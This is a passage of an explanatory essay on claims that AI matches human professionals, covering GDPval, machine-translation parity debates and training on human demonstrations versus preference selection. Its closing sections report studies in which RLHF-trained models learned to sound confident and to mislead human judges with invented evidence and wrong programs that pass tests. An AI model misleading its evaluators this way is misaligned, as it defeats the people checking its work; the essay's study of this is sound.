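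OpenAI chose the tasks, hired the graders and published its competitors' scores, which could bias the results. The 2025 results are some reassurance, because OpenAI's own paper ranked a rival's model first. But the company tested Claude through its ordinary user interface and its own models through a different set-up, so the ranking is less exact than it looks. OpenAI has also published the 220 tasks, and any developer can now tune a model to do well on that kind of work. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* criticizes the GPT-5.5 announcement for omitting competitors' scores on several benchmarks.

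### Tidy tasks and rare disasters

Beating a professional's deliverable on GDPval falls short of doing the professional's job. GDPval requests contain everything needed to do the task, which real requests seldom do, and finding out what a client or boss wants can be a large part of the work. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge. Even on the included tasks, models did best on those that take a professional under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer.

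Because a win rate doesn't show how bad the losing work was, the researchers had new experts grade the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of ratings judged the work bad or worse, including roughly 3% that judged it catastrophic, meaning errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's.

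If none of the deliverables that won or tied were catastrophic, 3% of losses comes to a little under 2% of everything GPT-5 produced. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how much a catastrophic mistake costs. The paper estimates that a professional's deliverable costs $361 on average. Having GPT-5 try first, paying an expert $86 to review the result and redoing the work when it isn't good enough reduces this to about $307, a saving of $54. The estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. These would wipe out the saving if they cost about $3,000 each on average and the reviewer missed all of them, or about $30,000 each and the reviewer missed one in ten. A mistake in a slide deck is unlikely to cost that much, but a wrong diagnosis could easily cost more.

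Professionals also make terrible mistakes, but the paper gives no comparable count for their deliverables. Van Veen and colleagues counted errors by both the model and the doctors, and found that the doctors made more.

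## Machine translation since 2018: testing claims of human parity

Claims that models match professionals are recent in office work, but translation researchers have been arguing about one since March 2018, when Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Within months, two groups re-examined the same translations and found the professionals' work better. By 2024, though, systems were outscoring human references on a much stricter test than Microsoft's.

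### Microsoft's test

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which systems translate new texts and people score the results. Hassan and colleagues used the 2017 Chinese-English news test. Bilingual crowd workers scored one sentence at a time for accuracy of meaning, without seeing the rest of the article. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations and excluded workers who failed to notice them.

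The researchers distrusted WMT's own reference, so they bought two more human translations. One agency translation was done from scratch, and the other was corrected Google Translate output, a method called post-editing. The crowd workers scored all three human texts alongside the systems' output.

| Translation | Average score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Human, from scratch | 68.5 |
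| Human, post-edited from Google Translate | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system of 2017 | 62.3 |
| Human, WMT's original reference | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translator | 56.0 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

In 2018, Microsoft's system and a human translation took the top two places, with no statistically significant difference between them. The system scored significantly higher than everything ranked below them, including a human reference translation of the same articles, which it beat by seven points.

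The tie is less solid than it looks from the number of ratings. Each average is based on at least 1,827 scores, but these cover only about 200 different sentences, each scored by three people in each of three rounds. In each of three new samples, the from-scratch translation scored higher than all of Microsoft's systems, leading the best of them by 0.01, 0.10 and 0.08 standard deviations. None of these leads was statistically significant, so each result counted as parity.

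### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Microsoft's paper gives two definitions of parity. Under the first, a machine reaches parity when a bilingual person judges its translation and a human's to be equivalent. The second, which Microsoft used as its test, requires only that there be no statistically significant difference between their scores. In a small study, a machine can easily meet the second definition without meeting the first.

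If researchers claim parity whenever raters show no statistically significant preference, the result depends partly on how much data they collect. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of translations and choose the human one in 55. If the two were truly equal, chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time, so the difference isn't significant and the machine counts as having reached parity. If raters compare 1,000 pairs and choose the human translation in 550, their rate of preference is the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time, so the machine counts as having failed.

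An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims equality. The researchers decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, for example a human win rate anywhere between 45% and 55%. They then test two hypotheses, that the true rate is 45% or lower and that it is 55% or higher, and claim equivalence only if they can reject both. At the usual 5% level, this means that the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie inside the margin. For $n$ pairs without ties and an observed rate $\hat{p}$ near one half, the interval is roughly

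$$\hat{p} \pm 1.645 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 pairs, the confidence interval extends about 8 points each way, so no result could pass the test. An exactly even split would pass with about 270 pairs, and a 52% win rate for the human translation would need about 750.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) note in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence. They still consider Microsoft's finding noteworthy, because the evaluation was careful by the standards of the time, but they object to what the raters were shown.

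### Whole articles instead of single sentences

Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience to compare the output of Microsoft's best system with the from-scratch human translation. The translators chose the better version, with ties allowed, for single sentences and for whole articles of about eight sentences. Some saw the Chinese source and judged which version better expressed its meaning (adequacy). Others saw only the two English texts and judged which was better English.

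| Judgment | Chose human | Chose machine | Human share, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 99 | 44 | 69% |

Like the crowd workers, the professionals found no significant difference in adequacy when they judged single sentences. When they judged whole articles, they significantly preferred the human version. The rise from 46% to 58% would also be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.01), although that calculation treats every judgment as independent, and several raters judged the same articles. The evidence that context affects fluency is weaker. The paper calls it strong, but a rise from 62% to 69% in samples of this size could easily occur by chance. The fluency results do show that the human translation was better English, which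 Microsoft didn't measure when it asked raters about accuracy.

Raters who see only single sentences can't tell when a name is translated inconsistently across an article. In one article about a new app, the human translator used the name "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, but Microsoft's system used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The system translated each sentence separately, so it couldn't use its earlier translations to keep the name consistent. Current language models can process a whole article at once and should make this mistake much less often, but raters still need the whole article to check.

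### Who judges, and where the source comes from

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues also reassessed Microsoft's claim. They found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine translations.

Toral and colleagues also checked the articles' original language. Researchers commonly used one test set for both translation directions, so some of the "Chinese" source texts were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the original's structure, which makes it easier for a machine to translate back into English. When they used only articles originally written in Chinese, they found that the system had not reached parity.

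The two replies' findings are not fully consistent. Läubli and colleagues also used only articles originally written in Chinese and hired professionals, yet their raters saw no significant difference in adequacy between single sentences. In their experiment, Toral's two factors were not enough to reveal the human advantage without context. Toral and colleagues had also given their raters context beyond the sentence, which may explain why they found a gap.

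*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), written by researchers from both groups, reports that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than Microsoft's. Hassan and colleagues had found incorrect words in 7.6% of 500 sentences from their own system and missing words in 5.5%, but they had not counted errors in the human translations for comparison.

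The organisers of WMT 2019 reported parity or better for English into German, English into Russian and German into English. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) describes a new evaluation in which more proficient raters saw more context and no reference translation. The results supported only the claim of parity for English into German.

### Counting errors instead of giving scores

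In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google replaced the overall score with a list of mistakes. They used a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator reads the source and the translation in the context of the document, marks each error, names its type (such as a mistranslation, an omission or bad grammar) and calls it major or minor. The score is a weighted sum, and lower is better:

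$$\text{MQM} = 25\,n_{\text{non-translation}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + n_{\text{minor}} + 0.1\,n_{\text{punctuation}}$$

Each $n$ is a number of errors. The first covers passages too bad to count as translation, and the last covers minor punctuation errors, which the third excludes.

The weights reflect a judgment about how much each type of error matters. A translation that gets the date of an election wrong and is otherwise perfect scores 5. One with six slightly awkward phrases scores 6, so it ranks lower. Some readers would reverse that order, as would raising the weight for major errors to 7.

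Freitag and colleagues applied the scheme to leading WMT 2020 systems for English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translation. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, even to those from systems that WMT's crowd workers had ranked above human translators.

The disagreement may be partly due to crowd workers preferring literal translations. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), crowd workers judging German-English output from WMT 2022 tended to rank human translations lower when these diverged from the reference, and to favour literal machine translations. A good translator often rewords or reorders a sentence, and someone checking it quickly may take that for a mistake. Läubli and colleagues suspected a similar preference even among professionals, because most of their adequacy raters were native speakers of Chinese and may have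 been comfortable with English that followed the Chinese closely.

### Literal references and BLEU

Automatic metrics can have the same bias, and they get it from the reference. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU Might Be Guilty but References Are Not Innocent*, found that ordinary references tend to share the stiff, literal language typical of translations. BLEU therefore favours systems that translate literally over those that write more naturally. The researchers had linguists paraphrase existing references, and scores computed from the paraphrases matched human judgments better. Adding more references to the standard BLEU calculation didn't help with high-quality output.

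Microsoft's 2018 data contain an extreme case. The table shows the crowd workers' scores alongside each system's BLEU scores against each of the three human translations.

| System | Crowd workers | BLEU: WMT reference | BLEU: post-edited | BLEU: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best | 69.0 | 28.1 | 29.9 | 20.7 |
| Sogou | 62.3 | 26.4 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| Microsoft's public translator | 56.0 | 24.4 | 28.8 | 17.1 |
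| Google Translate | 54.1 | 33.6 | 47.0 | 17.7 |

Crowd workers rated Google Translate lowest, but it had by far the highest BLEU score against the post-edited reference, which was edited from Google Translate's own output. It also scored highest against WMT's original reference, as would be expected if whoever produced that reference had also started with an online translator. Hassan and colleagues say crowd workers often do this when translating.

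Every system scores lower against the from-scratch translation, but the ranking matches the crowd workers' except that the bottom two are swapped. Combining all three references again favors Google Translate, which scores 59.4 to 45.6 for Microsoft's best system, because BLEU counts matches with any reference and one of them is mostly Google's wording. A fresh translation avoids this kind of contamination, but BLEU still can't give a higher score to a text that improves on the reference.

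### The human reference in WMT's rankings

WMT's organisers now include the reference translations in their MQM evaluations alongside the systems' outputs, and annotators mark errors in both. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the results for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Languages | Place of the human reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% |
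| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

This is much better evidence for machine translation than Microsoft had. The researchers who doubted earlier parity claims had argued for this kind of protocol, and human translators had come out clearly ahead under it in 2021. A switch to a more lenient method therefore can't explain why the humans fell behind in 2024.

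The table is less clear as evidence of a trend. Kim and colleagues say that the human reference is no longer the best translation available, which holds for all three language pairs in 2024. But two of those pairs don't appear in the earlier years, so their results may reflect weaker references or particularly good systems rather than a change over time. English to German is the only pair in all three years, and its human translations fall from the top of the ranking to the middle. The rankings also don't show which differences are statistically significant, so second of 15 could be a tie for first.

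A reference's ranking depends a good deal on who translated it. WMT had two English-German references in both 2022 and 2024, and they finished two places apart in the first year and three in the second. In 2023, eleven entries beat the Chinese-English reference, while the other two references came first. A poor reference translation seems a more likely explanation than a sudden advance by machines in one language pair.

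The share of segments with errors is a poor guide to a reference's rank. The 2022 English-Chinese reference had errors in 86% of its segments and still ranked first, while the 2024 English-Spanish reference had errors in only 19% and ranked eighth. The two percentages are hard to compare because annotators differ in strictness and segments differ in length, and Kim and colleagues warn against comparing MQM scores across years.

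MQM also limits what such a win can mean because it scores only errors. An error-free translation scores 0 whether it is dull or beautifully written, so a translator gets no credit for writing a better sentence than the system's, and may lose points if an annotator thinks the rewording goes too far. Ranking first shows that a system made fewer or less severe errors, but not that people would rather read its translation. Pairwise comparison of whole texts would test that preference more directly.

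Results from the 2024 contest also depend on the evaluation protocol. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared several ways of judging that year's translations and got inconsistent rankings. The systems surpassed the human reference on the paper's measures of accuracy. The paper also found that qualified annotators with enough time could distinguish between systems that WMT's evaluation had left tied.

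### References with a machine's help

WMT changed how it makes references for 2026 (WMT, 2026). It plans to encourage translators to post-edit machine output, and to provide no human reference for many language pairs.

In 2018, the post-edited translation scored slightly below the one written from scratch. Early results from 2026 suggest the opposite. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports scores from FACET, a reference-free LLM judge. Post-edited human translations had an average rank of 1.3 across the language pairs they appeared in, better than any system. Human translations from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the ranking.

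Post-editors now start from far better drafts than Google Translate offered in 2017, so they may produce better translations. Or the judge may give higher scores to text that stays close to the source, as post-edited machine output tends to, and lower scores to freer human choices. The paper mentions both explanations and says only human judgments can decide between them. Without those judgments, the 13.3 shouldn't count as evidence that unaided translators have fallen that far behind.

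Post-editing also changes what a comparison with a "human" translation tests. If a system loses to a post-edited text, that shows people can still improve on a machine's draft, but it doesn't show how the system compares with a person working alone.

Where no human reference exists, researchers can build substitutes. *In the Blind* (2026) describes "pseudo-references" chosen from candidate translations with the help of automatic metrics. Open language models supplied 55% of them, closed models 44% and post-editing 1%. Machine translations are then judged almost entirely against other machine translations, which carries the same risk of favouring similar systems as using model-written reference summaries.

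### When metrics agree with people as well as people do

Researchers evaluate a machine translation metric by how closely it agrees with a set of human judgments. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) evaluated other human annotators the same way and found that the best metrics often ranked level with them or above them. Freitag and colleagues had already found in 2021 that some metrics agreed with professionals' error marks more closely than crowd workers did.

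It sounds odd that a program could match one person's judgments better than another person does, but ordinary noise is enough to produce this. Suppose an annotator's score is a translation's true quality plus a random error, and that both vary equally, with a variance of 1. The correlation between two such annotators is then 0.5. For a metric whose own random error has variance $v$, the correlation with either annotator is

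$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1+v)}}$$

This is above 0.5 whenever $v$ is below 1. A metric therefore ranks above a human whenever it is less erratic than one annotator, even though the average of several annotators might still be much better than the metric. If a metric learned from people who share the test annotators' habits, such as a liking for literal translations, it will also get undeserved credit for reproducing those habits.

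Proietti and colleagues urge caution about calling this parity, and ask whether researchers can still measure improvements in metrics. When a metric and an annotator disagree, researchers can no longer safely assume the metric is wrong. Using more annotators per translation would help because their random errors would partly cancel out, though their shared biases would not.

The metrics are also weakest on the high-quality translations that decide claims of parity. *In the Blind* examined the translations that human judges liked best in the 2025 contest, with scores of 83 to 99 out of 100. Those scores fall in the range where its metrics are least able to distinguish better translations from worse ones.

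Another approach is to test metrics on cases with a known answer. Kim and colleagues damaged good references in seven ways and counted a metric as failing if it scored the same machine translation higher against the damaged reference than against the original. Native speakers preferred the undamaged reference 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties. Averaged over the seven kinds of damage, the two best metrics failed in 7% and 8% of cases, and two older similarity metrics failed in 15%.

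The metrics did worst on swapped names. The best metric failed on 23% of them, and chrF, which counts shared character sequences, failed on 98%. The chrF figure needs checking, because its scores rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. Replacing one painter's name with another's shouldn't make a reference that much more similar to the machine translation, so the altered references probably differed from the originals in other ways too.

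### What a parity claim has to state

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* turns the lessons of 2018 into advice. Researchers should hire professional translators as raters, show them documents, ask about fluency as well as adequacy, avoid heavily editing the human translations for fluency, and use source texts that aren't themselves translations. The later evidence adds more that a reader needs to know. A claim of parity should therefore state:

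- the languages, the direction and the kind of text, including the language in which it was first written;
- who made the human translation, under what conditions and with how much help from a machine, and preferably how a second translator did on the same texts;
- who the raters were, how much of the document they saw, and whether they scored, compared or marked errors;
- which quality they judged, since a system can be level on accuracy and behind on style;
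- how large a difference would count as negligible, and whether the data rule out anything larger.

Hassan and colleagues did state some of this, limiting their claim to one test set and saying that it might not generalise to other languages or kinds of text. The full claim would be that bilingual crowd workers, reading news sentences one at a time, gave similar accuracy scores to Microsoft's system and to one agency's translation. Some of the sentences had originally been translated from English, and nobody had tested whether the two were equivalent.

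## Human demonstrations as training data once raters prefer the model's text

A flawed reference translation distorts the scores of the systems compared with it. When the same translation serves as a demonstration, the model learns its flaws, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good and bad human texts alike. Once raters prefer the model's own text, further imitation of human texts may even make the model worse. Some developers have therefore asked people to choose between texts instead of writing them, although people can also make poor choices.

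### What fine-tuning rewards

For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration made up of the words $y_1, \dots, y_m$, supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the prompt and the words before it. A word with a probability of 5% adds 3.0 to the loss, and one with a probability of 50% adds only 0.7. Training adjusts the model to make the demonstration's words more probable.

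The formula doesn't measure whether a word is right. Suppose a newspaper reports that two libraries will close in June, but an annotator's summary says July. A model that gives "June" a probability of 90% and "July" 5% correctly favors "June", but training on that summary will push it towards "July".

Careful annotators also write bad lines. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open chat models, uses an annotator's poem about the first ten chemical elements as an example of its high-quality demonstrations. One line about nitrogen reads "More than eight (or Oxygen) in atmospheric make". Fine-tuning on the poem makes that line more probable along with the better ones.

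Over many demonstrations, the model learns the mixture. Suppose annotators write well 60% of the time and badly 40% of the time, and let $q$ be the probability that the model writes well. Leaving aside the exact wording, the average loss is

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q$ is 0.6. A perfect imitator therefore also writes well 60% of the time, with a loss of 0.67. A model that wrote well 97% of the time would have a loss of 1.42, so fine-tuning on these demonstrations would make it worse.

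### Picking the best of four

Suppose the imitator writes four responses to each prompt, each with an independent 40% chance of being bad, and a perfect judge picks the best. The result is bad only if all four are bad, so the chance of a good one is $1 - 0.4^4$, or about 97%. A new model that imitated only the chosen responses would write well about 97% of the time at the first attempt. This improvement requires no new human writing and no increase in the annotators' skill.

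Real judges make mistakes, so the last column of the table assumes a judge that labels each response good or bad and is right 80% of the time. The judge then picks at random from the responses it labeled good, or from all of them if it labeled none good.

| Responses to choose from | Good result, perfect judge | Good result, judge right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 74% |
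| 4 | 97% | 84% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 86% |

The fallible judge still outperforms the average annotator by a wide margin, but giving it more responses soon stops helping. About 14% of the responses it rates as good are bad, no matter how many it evaluates.

Selection can thus beat the average demonstrator with only imitated text and a decent judge, but the model won't necessarily beat the best demonstrator. An annotator who always writes well still does better than the model's 97%. And if only one demonstration in a thousand is brilliant, the best of four imitations will be brilliant about 0.4% of the time, while the person who wrote the brilliant one can presumably write another. The comparison also favours the model, since an ordinary annotator who wrote four independent drafts and had the same judge would reach 97% as well.

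### Meta's annotators stop writing and start choosing

Meta began with demonstrations, and its results improved notably when it replaced millions of examples from outside datasets with a smaller number written by its own contractors. Good demonstrations clearly help, as they did when Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned models on famous authors' books. Even so, Meta stopped collecting demonstrations once it had 27,540.

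To check the quality of the annotators' demonstrations, the team compared 180 of them with samples from the model trained on the demonstrations. The samples were often competitive with the human text, which surprised the team, so it shifted annotation effort from writing responses to comparing them. Annotators then made more than 1.4 million choices between pairs of responses, about 50 for every demonstration.

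The check is weak evidence that the model wrote as well as the annotators who supplied its training examples. *Llama 2* doesn't report how often the model's samples won or describe any blinding, and "competitive" need not mean preferred. But the check was only needed to decide where additional annotator time would be best spent, and a close result was enough for that.

The team's explanation resembles the 60% example. Annotators vary a lot, and a model that imitates them learns from their worst work too, while its performance is capped by the most skilled of them. People disagree less when they compare two responses, and they can recognise good writing that they couldn't have produced, as someone who can't paint may still judge a painting. The team also suggests that RLHF is what lets models write better than annotators on some tasks. That is a conjecture, since the report doesn't compare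 RLHF with equal effort spent on better demonstrations, a comparison that Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford in 2020.

Meta reported that its helpfulness reward model, which automatically judged responses, agreed with annotators on 63% of the test pairs about helpfulness, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 81% when annotators had called one response significantly better, but only 55% when they saw hardly any difference. As a model improves and gives fewer bad responses, more of the pairs will be close. Meta also had to keep collecting comparisons from the latest version of the model to keep the reward model accurate.

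### Translations that score below the model's

In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) asked whether the human translations used as training references were as good as those models could already produce. They took 2,009 sentences per translation direction from FLORES-200, a respected human-written collection, covering English paired with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. They translated these sentences with GPT-4 and with ALMA, a much smaller translation model.

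The scores came from two reference-free metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rather than from people. The table shows how often each one scored the model's translation above the human text.

| Direction and model | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Into English, ALMA | 73% | 60% |
| Into English, GPT-4 | 79% | 54% |
| From English, ALMA | 42% | 35% |
| From English, GPT-4 | 49% | 38% |

The models win only when translating into English, and that result is doubtful. FLORES-200 began with English sentences, which people translated into the other languages, so the English "reference" is the original and the "source" is a translation of it. For example, one Chinese source sentence gives the full name of Haiti's electoral council, while the English has only "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years". Xu and colleagues call the English flawed because it leaves out the name, which GPT-4 and ALMA include.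 But if the English came first, it left nothing out, and the translator added the name to the Chinese.

Only the lower half of the table compares models with human translators. There, the human translations have the higher average score on both metrics, but the model's version still scored higher in 35% to 49% of cases. If the metrics are even roughly right, a model trained always to imitate the human text is often learning from the worse of two available translations.

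The training method doesn't assume that either side is better. For each sentence, the researchers scored the human text, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's, kept the highest-scoring as the winner $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring as the loser $y_l$, and dropped the third. They then trained ALMA to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) \;-\; \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

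averaged over the sentences, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the winner. The first uses the same logistic function $\sigma$ as the Reddit reward model and falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser.

Fine-tuning on the winners alone slightly lowered ALMA's average KIWI-XXL score for translation from English, from 82.7 to 82.4, whereas the full method raised it to 85.7, above the human references in the test sets (83.5). So replacing the weaker demonstrations with better ones wasn't enough in this experiment, and training also required examples of what to avoid. The losers also had to be good translations. When the researchers instead created losers by deleting and swapping words in the winners, the score reached only 83.1. A human translation that narrowly loses is therefore still useful training data.

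The same two metrics were used to choose the training data and score the results, so the model may have learned to write text that scores well on those metrics. However, training on data selected with one metric raised scores on the others too. The researchers also argue that if a metric were easy to exploit, fine-tuning on the winning texts would have raised the scores. This argument is less convincing, because a stronger training method may exploit a metric even if fine-tuning can't.

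Better evidence comes from four bilingual speakers who rated ALMA's English translations of 400 Chinese sentences from before and after the new training. They rated the new translation higher in about 38% of cases and the old one higher in 22%, with the rest tied. That is a real improvement, but the speakers did not rate the human references, so the claim that those were worse than model output depends on the metrics.

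### When the dataset's text always wins

Other methods fix the winner in advance. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, the model answers each prompt in its training set, and its answer $y'$ always loses to the dataset's answer $y$. With $\pi_t$ for the previous version of the model and $\lambda$ for a constant that controls the size of the change, the loss is

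$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

The new version then writes its own answers, and the process repeats.

Training on human demonstrations makes sense while the model is the weaker writer. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the starting model made up exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. The dataset's answer said it had no current data and mentioned buses. After one round of training, the model stopped giving percentages. Its average score on a set of standard tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over all the rounds, with smaller gains in each successive round.

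SPIN's gains must eventually stop, because Chen and colleagues prove that training converges only when the model writes exactly as the dataset does. They acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits how good the model can become. A model that already writes better than those answers would get worse. In the earlier example, SPIN with the original demonstrations would move the model that writes well 97% of the time back towards 60%. SPIN would also have treated the Reddit user's own summary as the better one in the 70% of pairs where raters preferred the summary from OpenAI's 2020 model.

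The experiments don't test the method on human writing, however. The researchers describe their target as human data, but the dialogues in their training set, UltraChat200k, came from OpenAI's models. The experiments show that a small model can get closer to a stronger model's answers.

### Writers who choose the machine's version

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked writers to judge their own text against a model's, whereas so far other people or metrics have judged the human text. For each of three political propositions, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the finished paragraph. Writers edited the model's version until it reflected their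 opinion and said which version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

Writers preferred the model's paragraph to their own in 63.0% of 4,503 cases, preferred their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. The model's paragraph therefore won four in five of the cases where they had a preference. The writers knew which paragraph was which and had already written their own, so the choice can't be explained by ignorance of the source or a wish to avoid writing. About half of those who chose the model's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better.

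This is a problem for developers who pay people to write gold data. Annotators who can use a chatbot have a reason to submit its text, as crowd translators were doing with online translation tools in 2018. Asking annotators to correct a model's draft wouldn't add much human writing either, since the participants edited only 23% of the paragraphs and mostly made small changes. If a developer does keep chatbots out, it pays for text that most of its own writers might consider worse than the chatbot's. However, the participants had little at stake, and specialists writing in their own field might be harder to satisfy.

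The writers' preference is also a poor guide to what the data should contain. More than 10,000 readers, who didn't know how the paragraphs had been produced, rated the machine-assisted ones much more informative and somewhat clearer. But the same writers seemed 4.5 points more politically extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, when they had machine assistance. Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme.

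Warning writers about such changes had no reliable effect on what they chose. In a further experiment, Röttger and colleagues generated several paragraphs each time and automatically picked the one predicted to distort the writer's stance least. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the machine's version less often, in 48.8% of cases rather than 58.9%. The machine's paragraph may well be the better demonstration for a dataset meant to teach clear prose, but a dataset meant to record what people think and how they say it should use the clumsier human paragraph, even if its writer prefers the machine's.

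### The variety that selection removes

Selecting the response a judge likes best removes unfashionable writing as well as bad writing. Suppose 30% of good responses are plain, 70% are ornate, and the judge always slightly prefers ornate ones. The best of four is plain only when all four are, which happens 0.8% of the time. Imitating the annotators would have kept plain writing at 30%, whereas selection nearly eliminates it, even though no one thought it was bad.

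The political paragraphs show something similar in practice. On 22 of 29 qualities, readers' impressions of the machine-assisted paragraphs varied less than their impressions of the human ones. Machine assistance made writers who had sounded unsure sound much more confident and those who had sounded confident only a little more so, which made them sound more alike. The narrow vocabulary that Biswas and colleagues found in models' imitations of living poets may have a similar cause, though their study didn't test the effect of training.

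Less variety does little harm on questions with one correct answer, such as what the capital of France is. Meta's team gave successive versions of its model ten factual and ten creative prompts and collected 25 responses to each at different randomness settings. With more RLHF, responses to the factual prompts became more alike even at high randomness, while responses to the creative prompts stayed more diverse. But the team measured diversity by word overlap, so 25 poems with different words and the same moral would count as diverse.

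### Confident mistakes

Raters' tastes matter more when their scores hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality and another mark ten kinds of error in the same responses. The tasks were summarising news, describing products and explaining how to do things. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source did.

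They then instructed models to respond either assertively or cautiously, without telling the raters, and checked a sample of the responses for errors themselves. The table shows how many responses each group thought contained a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Requested tone | Crowd workers | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

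The crowd workers found the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each tone, so the rise in their column could be partly chance, and they knew what they were looking for. But the gap between the two groups in the last row is far too large to be chance. Assertive responses also tended to get higher quality scores, so a model trained on those scores could learn to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found a possible sign of this in Llama 2, which was more assertive than other models for the same rated quality, though the models also differed in other ways.

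The study's wording sometimes makes its results on human text sound clearer than they are. It reports that the human-written references got the lowest quality scores of the five sources, but they came last only among people who had also been looking for errors, and by a hundredth of a point. Among people who scored quality alone, the references came third.

Hosking and colleagues used instructions to change the tone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary preference training would make mistakes harder to catch. They took two 7-billion-parameter models that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations and trained both further with reinforcement learning. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

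For the reading questions, the model's reward came from either a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments or one trained on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program, which stood in for the quick checks people make. Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers from before and after this training, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew the programming language did the same for programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

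| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved: before | Wrong outputs approved: after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. In the first row, the judges' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, making them less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and slightly more time than before on the programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

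The models trained only to imitate people also made mistakes, but obvious ones. They argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, or wrote programs that failed the first test. After reinforcement learning, the models made consistent arguments and invented convincing evidence for them. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote.

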